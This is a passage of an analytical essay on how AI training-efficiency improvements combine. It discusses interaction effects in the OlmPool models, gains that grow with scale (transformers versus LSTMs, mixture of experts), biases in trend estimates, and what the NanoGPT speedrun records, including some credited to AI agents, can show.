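Gains can add up exactly in points without multiplying fully in compute, because the value of a point depends on how quickly scores rise with more compute. Suppose the old system gains 4 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A dataset that adds 4 points is then worth 10×, and a recipe that adds 2 points is worth 3.2×. Together they add 6 points, which the old system would need 32× the compute to match, so the gains appear to stack fully. But the new system may gain 6 points for every tenfold increase. It could then match the old score with a tenth of the compute, which makes the joint gain only 10×. The grid of 49 combinations cannot show how quickly each system's scores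 rise with compute, because every run in it was the same size.

How much the 0.72 means depends on what Patel and Han held fixed when they measured each kind of gain. They do not state which dataset they used when comparing recipes, or which recipe they used when comparing datasets. Three possibilities lead to three different readings:

- If they compared recipes on the oldest data and datasets with the oldest recipe, both gains come from adding one kind of improvement to an old system. The shortfall would then mean that better recipes and better data overlap.
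- If they compared recipes on the newest data and datasets with the newest recipe, both gains are ablation estimates. Since c is 15 and c²/(ab) is 43, ab would be only about 5, and recipes and data would help each other.
- If they compared datasets with the oldest recipe and recipes on the newest data, the two gains are successive steps from the old system to the new one. Their product should equal the joint gain, so the whole discrepancy would come from measurement error.

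They may have compared the recipes on FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered dataset from 2024, judging by their remark about GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model. That would rule out the first reading in its pure form but leave the other two open, so the direction of the interaction between recipes and data is unknown.

For a forecast, the joint figure of 1.57× a year is safer than either the product or the retained share, because it doesn't depend on how the separate gains combine. If private progress resembled public progress, a developer one year ahead of the field in both recipes and data would have a lead of 1.57×. Adding the two growth rates would give a lead of 1.87×. However, the experiments are small, and Patel and Han caution that filtering data carefully may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

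### Memory savings with hidden costs

Some improvements save resources but slightly reduce quality. Developers accept each reduction because it looks negligible, but several can combine into a large one. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in *Cracks in the Foundation*. Working with the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organization, they trained OlmPool, a collection of 26 models. Each has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 2,000 times as many as the models in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

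All 26 models trained on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then on another 10 billion tokens from long documents to help them handle longer inputs. They differed mainly in four design choices, each already used by at least one well-known family of open models.

Two of the choices save memory in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text. A standard transformer has many attention heads that search the earlier text in parallel, and each head keeps its own record of every token. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share a record, which reduces the number of records from 32 to 8 in a typical OlmPool model with this feature. Sliding-window attention limits three out of every four layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens.

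The other two choices are to use shorter passages of text during the main training run, which speeds it up, and to add a normalization step inside the attention mechanism, which makes training more stable.

The memory savings stack fully. Grouped-query attention cuts the stored records to a quarter, a 4× saving. For an input of about 32,000 tokens, sliding windows cut storage in three-quarters of the layers to an eighth, a 2.9× saving overall. A model with both features saves 11.6×, the product of the two, because grouped-query attention reduces the number of records per token and sliding windows reduce the number of tokens with stored records.

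The costs in quality combine very differently. Bertsch and colleagues tested the models on HELMET, a set of tasks that require a model to use information from long inputs. Four of their models isolate the two memory-saving features, with scores for inputs of about 32,000 tokens as follows:

| | Full attention | Sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records | 54.4 | 53.7 |
| Grouped-query attention | 52.4 | 44.8 |

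Sliding windows alone lowered the score by 0.7 points, and grouped-query attention alone lowered it by 2.0. If these losses added, a model with both features would score 51.7, but it scored 44.8. Bertsch and colleagues report that, across all their comparisons, sliding windows lowered scores by 1.1 points in models without grouped-query attention and by about 9 points in models with it.

Random variation cannot easily explain a difference this large. Four pairs of models, identical except for the random starting values of their parameters, show how much scores vary by chance. On long-text tests, the difference within a pair averaged 7.7% of the range across all 26 models and reached 17% at most. On HELMET, where the range was 26.5 points, that is about 2 points on average and 4.5 at most. The small drops from each feature alone are therefore indistinguishable from noise, but the 9-point drop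 from both together is well outside it. A second model with both features but different starting values scored 43.6, close to the 44.8 in the table.

Sliding windows can also lower scores when combined with features other than grouped-query attention. In two OlmPool models without grouped-query attention, but with the extra normalization and short training passages, sliding windows lowered the score from 42.9 to 35.0. The worst model, which combined sliding windows and grouped-query attention with a variant of the extra normalization, scored 29.9, compared with 56.4 for the best.

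Standard tests with short inputs barely reveal this problem. The models' average result on 16 such tests, taken before the training on long documents, explained only 17% of the variation in their later HELMET scores. Prediction error at the end of the main training run explained 29%, and even the best short-text measure explained only 39%. A developer that checked each feature on short texts would see little reason to reject any of them, and might not find the problem until it had paid for most of the training run.

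HELMET points do not translate directly into compute, so OlmPool does not provide a retained share. Bertsch and colleagues did test whether more training on long documents could make up for a poor design. They gave the worst design 50 billion tokens of such training, and it still scored lower than the design of Meta's Llama 3 did after 1 billion. They also compared two of the designs at several points in main training, up to 2 trillion tokens, and the gap stayed about the same from 140 billion onward.

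The interactions in OlmPool are not all in the same direction. Models with all four features were not consistently worse than models with three. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that some of the features do similar damage, since sliding windows and short training passages both limit how far back a model can look. The number of the four features a model has explains 67% of the variation in scores, even though this count treats every feature as equally harmful and ignores interactions. Like Patel and Han's 88%, the figure is a poor guide to how badly a particular pair may combine.

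A rival that obtains a leader's method may get much less from it if the rest of its system is different, and may have to copy other parts of the leader's design as well. Researchers developed most long-document training methods on Llama models. In OlmPool, the same method worked far better on the Llama 3 design than on designs modeled on Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, two other open models.

### What a decisive experiment would require

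A conclusive test would train a separate model with each combination of the improvements, which means 16 models for four improvements. The results would show what each improvement adds on its own, what the finished system loses without it, and which improvements interact. Gundlach and colleagues could then tell whether their four changes overlap or help each other, and Patel and Han's question about the fixed recipe and dataset would no longer arise.

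For larger sets of improvements, researchers could test each one alone, all of them together, and the complete system with each one removed in turn. With twelve improvements, the removals add 12 runs to the 14 needed to calculate the retained share. If adding an improvement to the original system raises efficiency more than removing it from the complete system lowers it, the improvement overlaps with the others. If adding it raises efficiency less, the others make it more effective. The comparison would still miss opposite interactions that cancel out.

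Neither design works for hundreds of tiny improvements, which AI agents are likely to produce. None of these three studies tested such a set, and their results for a few large changes may not carry over. One practical approach would be to test the improvements in bundles. A hundred independent improvements of half a percent each could go into four random bundles of 25. Each bundle would improve efficiency by about 1.13×, which is much easier to detect than half a percent, and 16 runs would cover every combination of bundles. Even if the bundles stacked fully, improvements within a bundle could still overlap. Repeating the experiment with new random bundles would help to reveal this.

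Researchers would also have to retune the settings for every combination. Otherwise, a combination might do worse only because its settings don't suit it. For example, researchers long thought that SGD, a simpler procedure than Adam for adjusting parameters, was inherently worse for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues measured Adam's advantage over SGD at 1.67×, but they cite later work that found only a very small gap with the right settings. Bertsch and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per training step) for all 26 models. They argue that this was reasonable because the models were so similar, and a trial with a different learning-rate schedule gave nearly the same results. Sharing settings would be riskier if the models differed more in design.

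Retuning need not take very much compute. For the fitted curves, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of several sizes, and each trial used about 5% of a normal run's tokens. Tuning the learning rate this way adds about 40% to the compute needed for a single run.

The experiment should cover several sizes of model, because improvements found on small models may not work on large ones. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a startup that builds AI for programming, reports that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. It credits its own efficiency to the "multiplicative result" of tens of changes, but the total gain alone cannot show how well they stack, because a developer could describe any total as the product of successive steps, however much the changes overlapped.

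Magic's results also show why one test is not enough. Measured by prediction error, its training was 21 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, on mathematics papers and 120 times as efficient on computer science papers. Two improvements could likewise stack on one kind of text and overlap on another, and OlmPool shows that a test with short inputs can miss a large interaction.

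With 16 combinations, three sizes and three repetitions, the full experiment would take 144 runs, plus tuning. At the scale of Gundlach and colleagues' models, this would take little computing, since their final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. It would take far more at the scale of OlmPool, for which Bertsch and colleagues used about 170,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train 26 models, or roughly 6,500 hours each. The 48 runs at that size alone would take more than 300,000 hours. A large AI company could do this, but it would have little reason to publish the results if rivals could learn from them which improvements work best together.

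## Gains that change with the size of the training run

An improvement may save half the computation in a small training run and nine-tenths of it in a large one. Its compute-equivalent gain is then 2× in the small run and 10× in the large one, and multiplying either figure by the gains from other improvements gives a total that holds only for runs of that size. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the transformer's gain grows with size in this way. If they are right, developers with more computing power get more out of the same published methods, and some of the progress that seems to come from new discoveries comes from a few old ones becoming more valuable as training runs grow.

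### Constant gains and growing gains

Researchers usually describe how a model improves with more training by a power law:

avoidable error = a × C^(−α)

Here C is the computation used in training, a is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. The law covers only avoidable error. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would guess some tokens wrong. If α is 0.1, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the avoidable error by about 21%.

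An improvement that lowers a but leaves α unchanged saves the same fraction of the computation in runs of every size, so one number describes it fully. An improvement that raises α saves a larger fraction in larger runs, so a test on a small model may greatly understate its value to a leading developer.

### Transformers against LSTMs

To measure the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for each design. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

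The small difference between these exponents has a large effect on the computation needed. Cutting the avoidable error from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 99 times as much computation for an LSTM, but only about 27 times as much for a transformer. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore rises from 7.9× at an avoidable error of 3.4 to 29× at 2.5.

Most of the other changes tested gave about the same gain at every size. The modern transformer and the 2017-style one had nearly identical exponents, as did transformers trained with Adam and with SGD.

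The LSTM's exponent comes from training runs that cover a narrow range of sizes. Gundlach and colleagues' curves start at 10¹⁶ operations, and their largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷, by the usual estimate. On their curve, an LSTM would need several times more than that to reach the stricter level of error, so even the 29× probably involves some extrapolation. They found little published work on how to train LSTMs at increasing sizes, and they accept that better settings might improve the exponent. In their small runs, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, cut one LSTM's total error from 6.5 to 5.9.

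Earlier findings are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies in which design changes barely altered the scaling exponent, but they also cite a study of speech models in which Droppo and Elibol found that transformers improve faster with size than LSTMs do.

### Rebuilding a decade of progress

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level the trend among notable models had reached by 2023. They wanted to see whether a few inventions could explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from historical trends. Besides the transformer, they included a change in how developers divide computation between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra computation into larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and training text should grow at about the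 same pace.

The gain from switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's first shrinks and then grows as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ operations, almost nothing at 10¹⁹, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7× at 10²³. Kaplan's advice was nearly right for runs of about 10¹⁹ operations and got worse for smaller and larger runs. A developer that tested the switch only at about 10¹⁹ operations would have seen no reason to make it.

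For 2023, the reconstruction has three factors:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with a transformer that follows Kaplan's advice
- 3.7× from adopting the Chinchilla balance
- 2.6× from changes whose gain does not depend on size, mainly 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, and 1.33× for the four transformer changes they had reverted together

The total is about 3,360×, and the two factors that depend on the size of the training run, 352× and 3.7×, account for 88% of its logarithm. These two are successive steps on one path, so multiplying them does not require the improvements to be independent. The 2× for mixture of experts comes from other researchers' experiments, so including it in the product does assume independence.

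Versions of the paper give different totals, and people still quote the older ones:

| Version | Progress up to | LSTM to transformer | Chinchilla balance | Other changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2025 | 846× | nearly 10× | about 2.6× | 21,400× |
| First version | 2023 | 725× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 6,930× |
| Current version | 2023 | 352× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 3,360× |

The 21,400× covers two more years than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, so the two figures match less closely than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 meeting of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives 6,930×. The fall from that figure to 3,360× comes entirely from the comparison between transformers and LSTMs. The first version included no LSTM above 11.2 million parameters. The current version includes larger ones, and the transformer's advantage in it grows more slowly with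 size.

A revision that halves the total is not surprising, since small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a wide range of compute. Between 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations, the fitted exponents imply that the transformer's gain grows 48-fold. If the LSTM's exponent were 10% higher, the gain would grow only 18-fold, and if it were 10% lower, 129-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gave totals from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes Ho and colleagues' estimate, which is about 45 times the low end.

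Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic. He pointed out that the gains may depend on size differently at different sizes. He also thinks better data explains much of the progress, an explanation Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Their experiments make it likely that the transformer's advantage grows with computation, but the 3,360× figure is better read as a demonstration that two inventions could account for most of the historical trend.

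### What a larger budget adds

If the exponents are right, they also show how much more a large developer gets from a public improvement. A transformer that matches an LSTM trained with C operations needs an amount of computation proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The gain is C divided by that amount, so it grows as

C^(1 − 0.72) = C^0.28

Suppose one developer plans an LSTM training run ten times as large as another's. If both switch to transformers, and each aims for the quality its LSTM run would have reached, the first developer's efficiency gain is about 1.9 (10^0.28) times the second's.

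Developers usually spend their whole budget, though, and end up with better models than they had planned. Measured by the transformer's own computation, the gain grows as C^0.39, so a budget ten times as large brings 2.4 times the gain. Either way, the developer with the larger budget has an advantage even when both developers can read the same paper and use the same code.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore think new designs could widen the inequality between developers. How much the gap widens depends on which design is used as the baseline. The larger developer's effective compute goes from 10 times its rival's to 24 times (10 × 2.4) when measured relative to the LSTM, but stays at 10 times when measured relative to the transformer. Part of the increase shows up in the models' performance, since the larger developer's avoidable error was 14% lower than its rival's with LSTMs and is 19%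 lower with transformers.

But the rival's lag in months does not grow. If its computing power grows 4.1× a year, it will reach the larger developer's present budget in about 20 months, whichever design they both use. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier. Improvements that raise the exponent only rescale one of the model's growth rates and leave its conclusions unchanged.

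An improvement of this kind can also amplify an existing growth advantage. If the leader's computing power grows 5× a year and its rivals' grows 4×, its lead in physical computation grows 1.25× a year, while its lead in effective compute, measured relative to the LSTM, grows 1.36×. If everyone's computing power grows at the same rate, a public improvement gives the leader no growth advantage.

An improvement whose gains grow with the size of the training run would be much more valuable if a developer kept it private. Had one company kept the transformer to itself while computing power grew 4.1× a year, its lead over LSTM users with equal budgets would have grown about 1.7× a year without any further discovery. That is almost as much as a leader gains from making 12 private improvements a year, each of 5%, if they stack fully. The comparison depends on a company keeping an unusually large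 improvement secret for years, but the inventors of the transformer published it at once.

The retained share is also ambiguous when gains depend on size. Suppose a method cuts computation tenfold at every size, for both LSTMs and transformers, and switching from an LSTM to a transformer also gives a 10× gain at the developer's present budget. If the developer aims for the quality it could already reach with a transformer, the two gains stack exactly, for a joint gain of 100×. If it spends the same budget as before, the tenfold saving has the effect of a run ten times as large, in which the transformer is worth 2.4 times as much. The joint gain is then 244×, and the retained share is 1.19 instead of 1. Two careful experiments on the same improvements could therefore find different retained shares because one held quality fixed and the other held the budget fixed.

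### The choice of starting method

Gundlach and colleagues found that the same models improved by 63% a year against one baseline and not at all against another. This is their most surprising result about growth rates, and it follows from the same arithmetic. They imagined a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, all of the same design, each trained with about four times as much computation as the one from the year before.

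Compared with an LSTM, each model has a larger gain than the last because the gain grows with computation. Raising 4.1 to the power of 0.28 or 0.39 gives growth of 1.5× or 1.7× a year, on either side of the researchers' figure of 63%. In this example, the 63% comes from buying more chips, without any new discoveries. Compared with a transformer that uses its whole network for every token, the gain does not grow, because the researchers took it to be 2× at every size.

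Forecasters can easily mistake this kind of growth for new discoveries. Suppose that measured efficiency triples every year, and that a factor of 1.63 comes from old discoveries becoming more valuable. New discoveries then supply only the remaining factor of 1.84. If a leader made twice as many discoveries as the rest of the field, all of the same size, shared none of them, and its discoveries stacked fully, it would gain a lead of 1.84× in a year. A forecaster who credited the whole trend to new discoveries would predict a lead of 3×.

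The measured rate of progress also depends on the quality level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied the same calculation to image classifiers at several levels of accuracy. The computation needed halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, every 6.7 months at 80%, every 5.4 months at 84% and every 0.67 months at 88%. The last figure is probably an artifact, because 88% was about the best accuracy any system had reached, so few models could have informed the estimate. The more gradual increase in the rate of progress between 60% and 84% is consistent with newer methods helping most at high levels of performance, although it could have other causes.

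### What trends can show about stacking

Ho and colleagues estimate that computation needs halve every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Because this estimate measures only the overall rate of improvement, it cannot separate the number of discoveries from how well they stacked. It is also consistent with much of the trend coming from a single invention that became more valuable as training runs grew.

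Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their statistical model, partly to check for this. The version they preferred has fixed exponents and explained about 91% of the variation in results held back for testing. Versions with different or changing exponents typically explained between 88% and 91%, so the data did little to distinguish improvements that depend on size from those that do not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated progress from scores on many tests, could not check for dependence on size because it had too few models that spanned several orders of magnitude of computation.

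The model also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this rules out one company having better algorithms than another. The model therefore can't be used to measure a leader's advantage in algorithms. The assumption can also distort the estimated trend, because developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

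If the companies with the best methods use modest datasets because they can win without large ones, small datasets appear to work almost as well as large ones, and the statistical model underestimates the effect of data. Because datasets have grown over time, the model's estimate of progress over time then includes improvements that came from more data, so it is too high. If the companies with the best methods instead have the largest datasets, the estimate is too low.

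Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had used. When true progress in data efficiency was 45% a year, a correlation of −0.5 between the quality of methods and the amount of data raised the estimate to 93%, while a correlation of +0.5 lowered it to 16.5%. He warns that the sizes of these errors depend on how much methods differ between companies, an amount he had to assume.

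Whitfill also roughly estimated the bias. Controlled experiments had found that error fell as data increased, with an exponent of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' estimate was about 0.04. Their method divides by this exponent, so their rate of progress could be about nine times too high. Dividing the logarithm of the whole 22,000-fold gain by nine would leave a gain of only about 3×. That is hard to believe, because the modern transformer beat the LSTM by more than that even in tiny models. Whitfill calls his estimate a first pass and notes that many other things could explain the difference. Ho and colleagues attribute it to the sizes of the models in their data.

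Other trend estimates have similar problems. A later recalculation of Ho and colleagues' result, with updated data, gave a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× a year. According to Epoch AI, direct comparisons of individual models sometimes give absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million times, in a year. Epoch AI's range of 2× to 50× a year reflects this uncertainty, but a better estimate of the total would still not show the retained share. Whitfill's proposal to run more experiments in which researchers control both the computation and the method is the right way to find that share.

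### Which changes need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided improvements into those that work at every size and those whose main benefits appear only with a lot of computation. They put the transformer, mixture of experts and two ways of economizing on attention in the second group. They then tested several changes by adding them to a small model modeled on GPT-2, in one version with about 50 million parameters and another with about 110 million:

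| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query attention makes all the attention heads share one record of the earlier text, and sparse attention limits each token to drawing on only some of the earlier tokens. Both made training less efficient in the smaller model but made little difference in the larger one.

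This fits the idea that some methods need scale to work, but it does not show either method becoming useful. The published figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention finished with a prediction error of 3.418, clearly better than the unmodified model's 3.542. Sanderson and colleagues define gain so that a method with a lower final error must score above 1×, yet they report 0.96× for sparse attention. Multi-query attention has the same problem to a smaller degree.

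The gains from the changes described as independent of computation also varied with model size. Together, the three changes produced a gain of 3.48× in the smaller model and 1.80× in one about twice the size, which is less than half as much on a logarithmic scale. If that decline continued, these changes would help small developers more than large ones, the opposite of the transformer's effect, but two model sizes are too few to show whether it would.

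The size of a gain also depends on whether it is measured in operations or in time. FlashAttention reorganizes how a chip moves data during attention and hardly changes the amount of arithmetic, so its gain in operations is close to 1×. But it cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 in the smaller model and from 484 minutes to 320 in the larger one, so its gain in time grew from 1.28× to 1.51×.

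The same experiments provide some evidence on stacking that Gundlach and colleagues' ablations could not. Sanderson and colleagues added each change alone to the same starting model, then added all three together. The product of the separate gains is 3.65× in the smaller model and 1.92× in the larger one, which gives retained shares of 0.96 and 0.90. The three changes stacked almost fully, with perhaps a slight overlap. But FlashAttention contributed almost nothing to either product, so the experiments effectively test only whether the other two changes stack.

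Henry Josephson, a member of the team, estimated in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that advances needing scale supplied perhaps 99% of the historical gain, but he does not show how he calculated this. Taking logarithms of the gains that he and his colleagues collected from published work gives a share of 86% to 89%. That is very close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both figures depend heavily on the transformer.

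If the best improvements look poor in small models, developers with little computing power will also have trouble finding them. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few training runs were at the frontier. Josephson replied that what leading companies call a small experiment may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outsiders have. The largest developers would then still have an advantage in finding improvements, but it would depend more on their budget for experiments than on the size of their final training run.

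### The dispute over mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Researchers disagree about how much computation this saves in training and whether the saving grows with the size of the training run.

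Gundlach and colleagues estimated that mixture of experts gives a gain of at most 2×, after reviewing several studies, some of which found less. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 7× to 11×. The 11× comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million and performed about the same or worse. The two models also differ in their data, chips and many other methods, so the comparison is weak evidence for the effect of mixture of experts alone. The 7× is much better supported because it comes from an experiment comparing models that used the same amount of arithmetic per token.

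More recent work supports the idea that gains grow with the size of the training run. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the advantage over ordinary transformers depends mainly on the fraction of experts that are active, and that it grows with the computing budget. Its formula, fitted to designs with gains below 6×, also predicted the larger gains of designs left out of the fit. Forethought's essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) reports a gain of 7× from this work for runs of 10²² operations, and 20× from another study for runs of only 10²⁰. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent.

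Part of the disagreement is about dates, because Gundlach and colleagues studied progress up to 2023. They accept that the gains from later methods for increasing the number of experts may depend on size. A gain of 2× may be fair for the designs of that period but too low for current ones. If a gain of 7× had been available in 2023, their total would rise from 3,360× to almost 12,000×. Their example of zero growth would also change if the mixture-of-experts gain grew with computation, because the same series of models would then improve relative to ordinary transformers too.

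### Progress when computation stops growing

If past gains depended on ever-larger training runs, progress might slow sharply once the runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Instead of capability being the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by training computation, T, they consider

capability = min(A, T) × T

When T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 200 adds nothing until the developer has more computation. If gains work this way, a leader could discover far more improvements than its rivals and not yet benefit from the extra ones.

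Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the simple product is wrong, which is too strong for results from such small models. Cunningham and colleagues also offer another reading of the evidence, in which researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing and had little reason to look for anything else. If computation stopped growing, researchers could look instead for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of computation, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

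Forethought argues that dependence on size could raise or lower expected progress at fixed computation. Its case for lowering the estimate rests on historical data. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the essay compares the 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025, when training runs were growing, with a 155-fold gain for runs held at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. The 155-fold gain comes mostly from the transformer, so progress at that size since the transformer's introduction would be slower still.

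The case for raising it is that each increase in computation may make new kinds of improvement possible. If so, past improvements are a poor guide to what researchers could find at the next level. If growth paused at 10³² operations, they might have many useful methods that do nothing at 10²⁷. This possibility is a good reason to be less certain, but no evidence yet shows that these additional improvements exist.

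Larger runs could also make big improvements easier to notice. Forethought gives the example of a world that had never discovered the transformer. By 2026, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one, so researchers with enough computing power would notice the gain without much skill. Rivals could then rediscover a leader's secret more easily as their own computing power grew.

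Some improvements lose value in large runs. The essay cites research in which filtering the training text helped at small budgets but helped less as computation increased, until it was best not to filter at all. The essay also discusses reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. This probably works much better in large models, because they solve enough problems at the start to learn from their successes, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with size. Epoch AI says that AI systems improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training computation. It attributes this more to better data than to methods that need scale.

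## Improvements added one after another, by people and by AI systems

Few experiments have combined more than a handful of improvements, but engineers have kept public records of much longer series, in which each improvement is added to all the earlier ones. Dozens of small gains have built up into very large ones. The records are still poor evidence that the gains are independent, because they include a change only if it helps with the earlier ones already in place.

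### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants set a record by changing a shared training program so that the model reaches a prediction error of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text sooner than before. Every run uses a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31×, or 4.6% per record on average.

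No stretch of the contest looked much like that average. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the size of every step since January 2025, and together with METR's figures the list gives this history:

| Period | Steps | Time at the end | Gain | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | First 20 records | 179.5 s | 15× | 15% |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | Next 57 records | 86.1 s | 2.1× | 1.3% |
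| After March 2026 | Next 14 | 67.6 s | 1.3× | 1.7% |
| By October 2026 | One | 39.9 s | 1.7× | – |
| October 28, 2026 | One (Brunborg's own) | 6.7 s | 6.0× | – |

In the first 20 records, contestants mostly caught up with methods that researchers had already published. METR classified all 77 records by where the idea came from. The gains from ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries multiply to 6.7×, those from ideas they adapted to 3.0×, and those from ideas they invented to only 1.6×. METR also rated how deep each idea was, and credits about 21× of the 31× to shallow and moderate changes. One record gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released library for attention. Muon, an optimizer (a procedure for adjusting parameters) that a contestant invented for the third record, was a deep change. Developers have since used it to train much larger models,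 including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later ones were inventions.

The speedup exaggerates how fast the field makes discoveries, because so much of it was catching up. A gain of 31× in 22 months is 6.5× a year. METR cites estimates by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach that start from OpenAI's original training of GPT-2 in 2019, and both find that efficiency, measured in operations, has grown only about 1.6× to 1.7× a year. Training time is a fair proxy for computation here. It also falls when the chips are used better, but *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that most of the time saved came from doing fewer operations.

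In the first half of 2025 the NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes, and some observers thought the contest was finished. The record then fell by another fifth, as *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes, and kept falling by about one percent at a time. Late in 2026 the improvements suddenly became much larger. One entry combined a new optimizer, lower-precision arithmetic, a shallower network and several other changes to cut the record from 67.6 seconds to 39.9, and Herman Brunborg then reported a time of 6.7 seconds.

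Brunborg noticed that the server's ordinary processors sat mostly idle during training, so he used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in a collection of 37 billion tokens. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This produced a gain of almost 6×, more than the 5.4× that contestants had achieved in total since January 2025. Matching it would have taken about 140 improvements of 1.3% each, so a forecast extrapolated from 2025 would have been far too low.

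Part of this gain may be specific to the contest's test. The sample of web text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that also appear a few times in the hint table. On passages like these, the error falls to between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Brunborg writes that most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases. Either way, a model can now reach an average error of 3.28 by predicting repeated text almost perfectly and other text worse than earlier record holders did. On text that repeats less, the compute-equivalent gain could be much smaller than 6×.

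### Records with an AI agent's name on them

Up to March 2026, the official history credits four records to an AI agent together with a human. METR describes what the agents did, and Brunborg's list gives the time each one saved:

| Agent | Change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Better coordination between chips and better connections between distant layers | 1.2% |
| Locus | Merging steps of the error calculation into one low-level program | 0.9% |
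| Aster | Better memory access in low-level programs | 0.5% |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts early in training | 1.3% |

Together, the four records by AI agents come to an improvement of about 1.04×, or 5% of the progress (in logarithms) between the 20th record and the 77th. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate, and none is an invention, but METR thinks they look much like recent records by people. Four cases are too few to say more. It isn't known how many attempts failed first, how much computing the agents used or how closely people directed them. Station found a bug that human contestants had missed for months, in which the compiled program silently ignored a setting.

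Agents kept contributing after March. In June, Wang (2026) reported that AI-driven work by the startup Recursive had cut the record by 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

### What a list of records can prove

Suppose one change makes training 1.25× faster by itself, a second makes it 1.15× faster, and the two together make it 1.30× faster. The product of the separate gains is 1.44×, so they overlap, with a retained share of 0.72. The order in which contestants find the changes determines how much credit each finder gets. If the 1.25× change comes first, the list of records has a gain of 1.25× followed by one of 1.04×. If the 1.15× change comes first, the list has 1.15× followed by 1.13×. Both lists multiply to 1.30×, and the overlap can't be seen in either.

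Redundant changes never become speedrun records, so the improvements would appear to stack perfectly even if contestants had discarded nine redundant changes for every change they kept.

When k counts only the improvements that passed a test on the leader's current system, and m is the gain measured in that test, the retained share s is 1 by construction, because overlap has already lowered k and m. A forecaster who takes k and m from a list of records and then discounts the result for imperfect stacking counts the overlap twice. The discount applies to gains that researchers measured separately on some older system.

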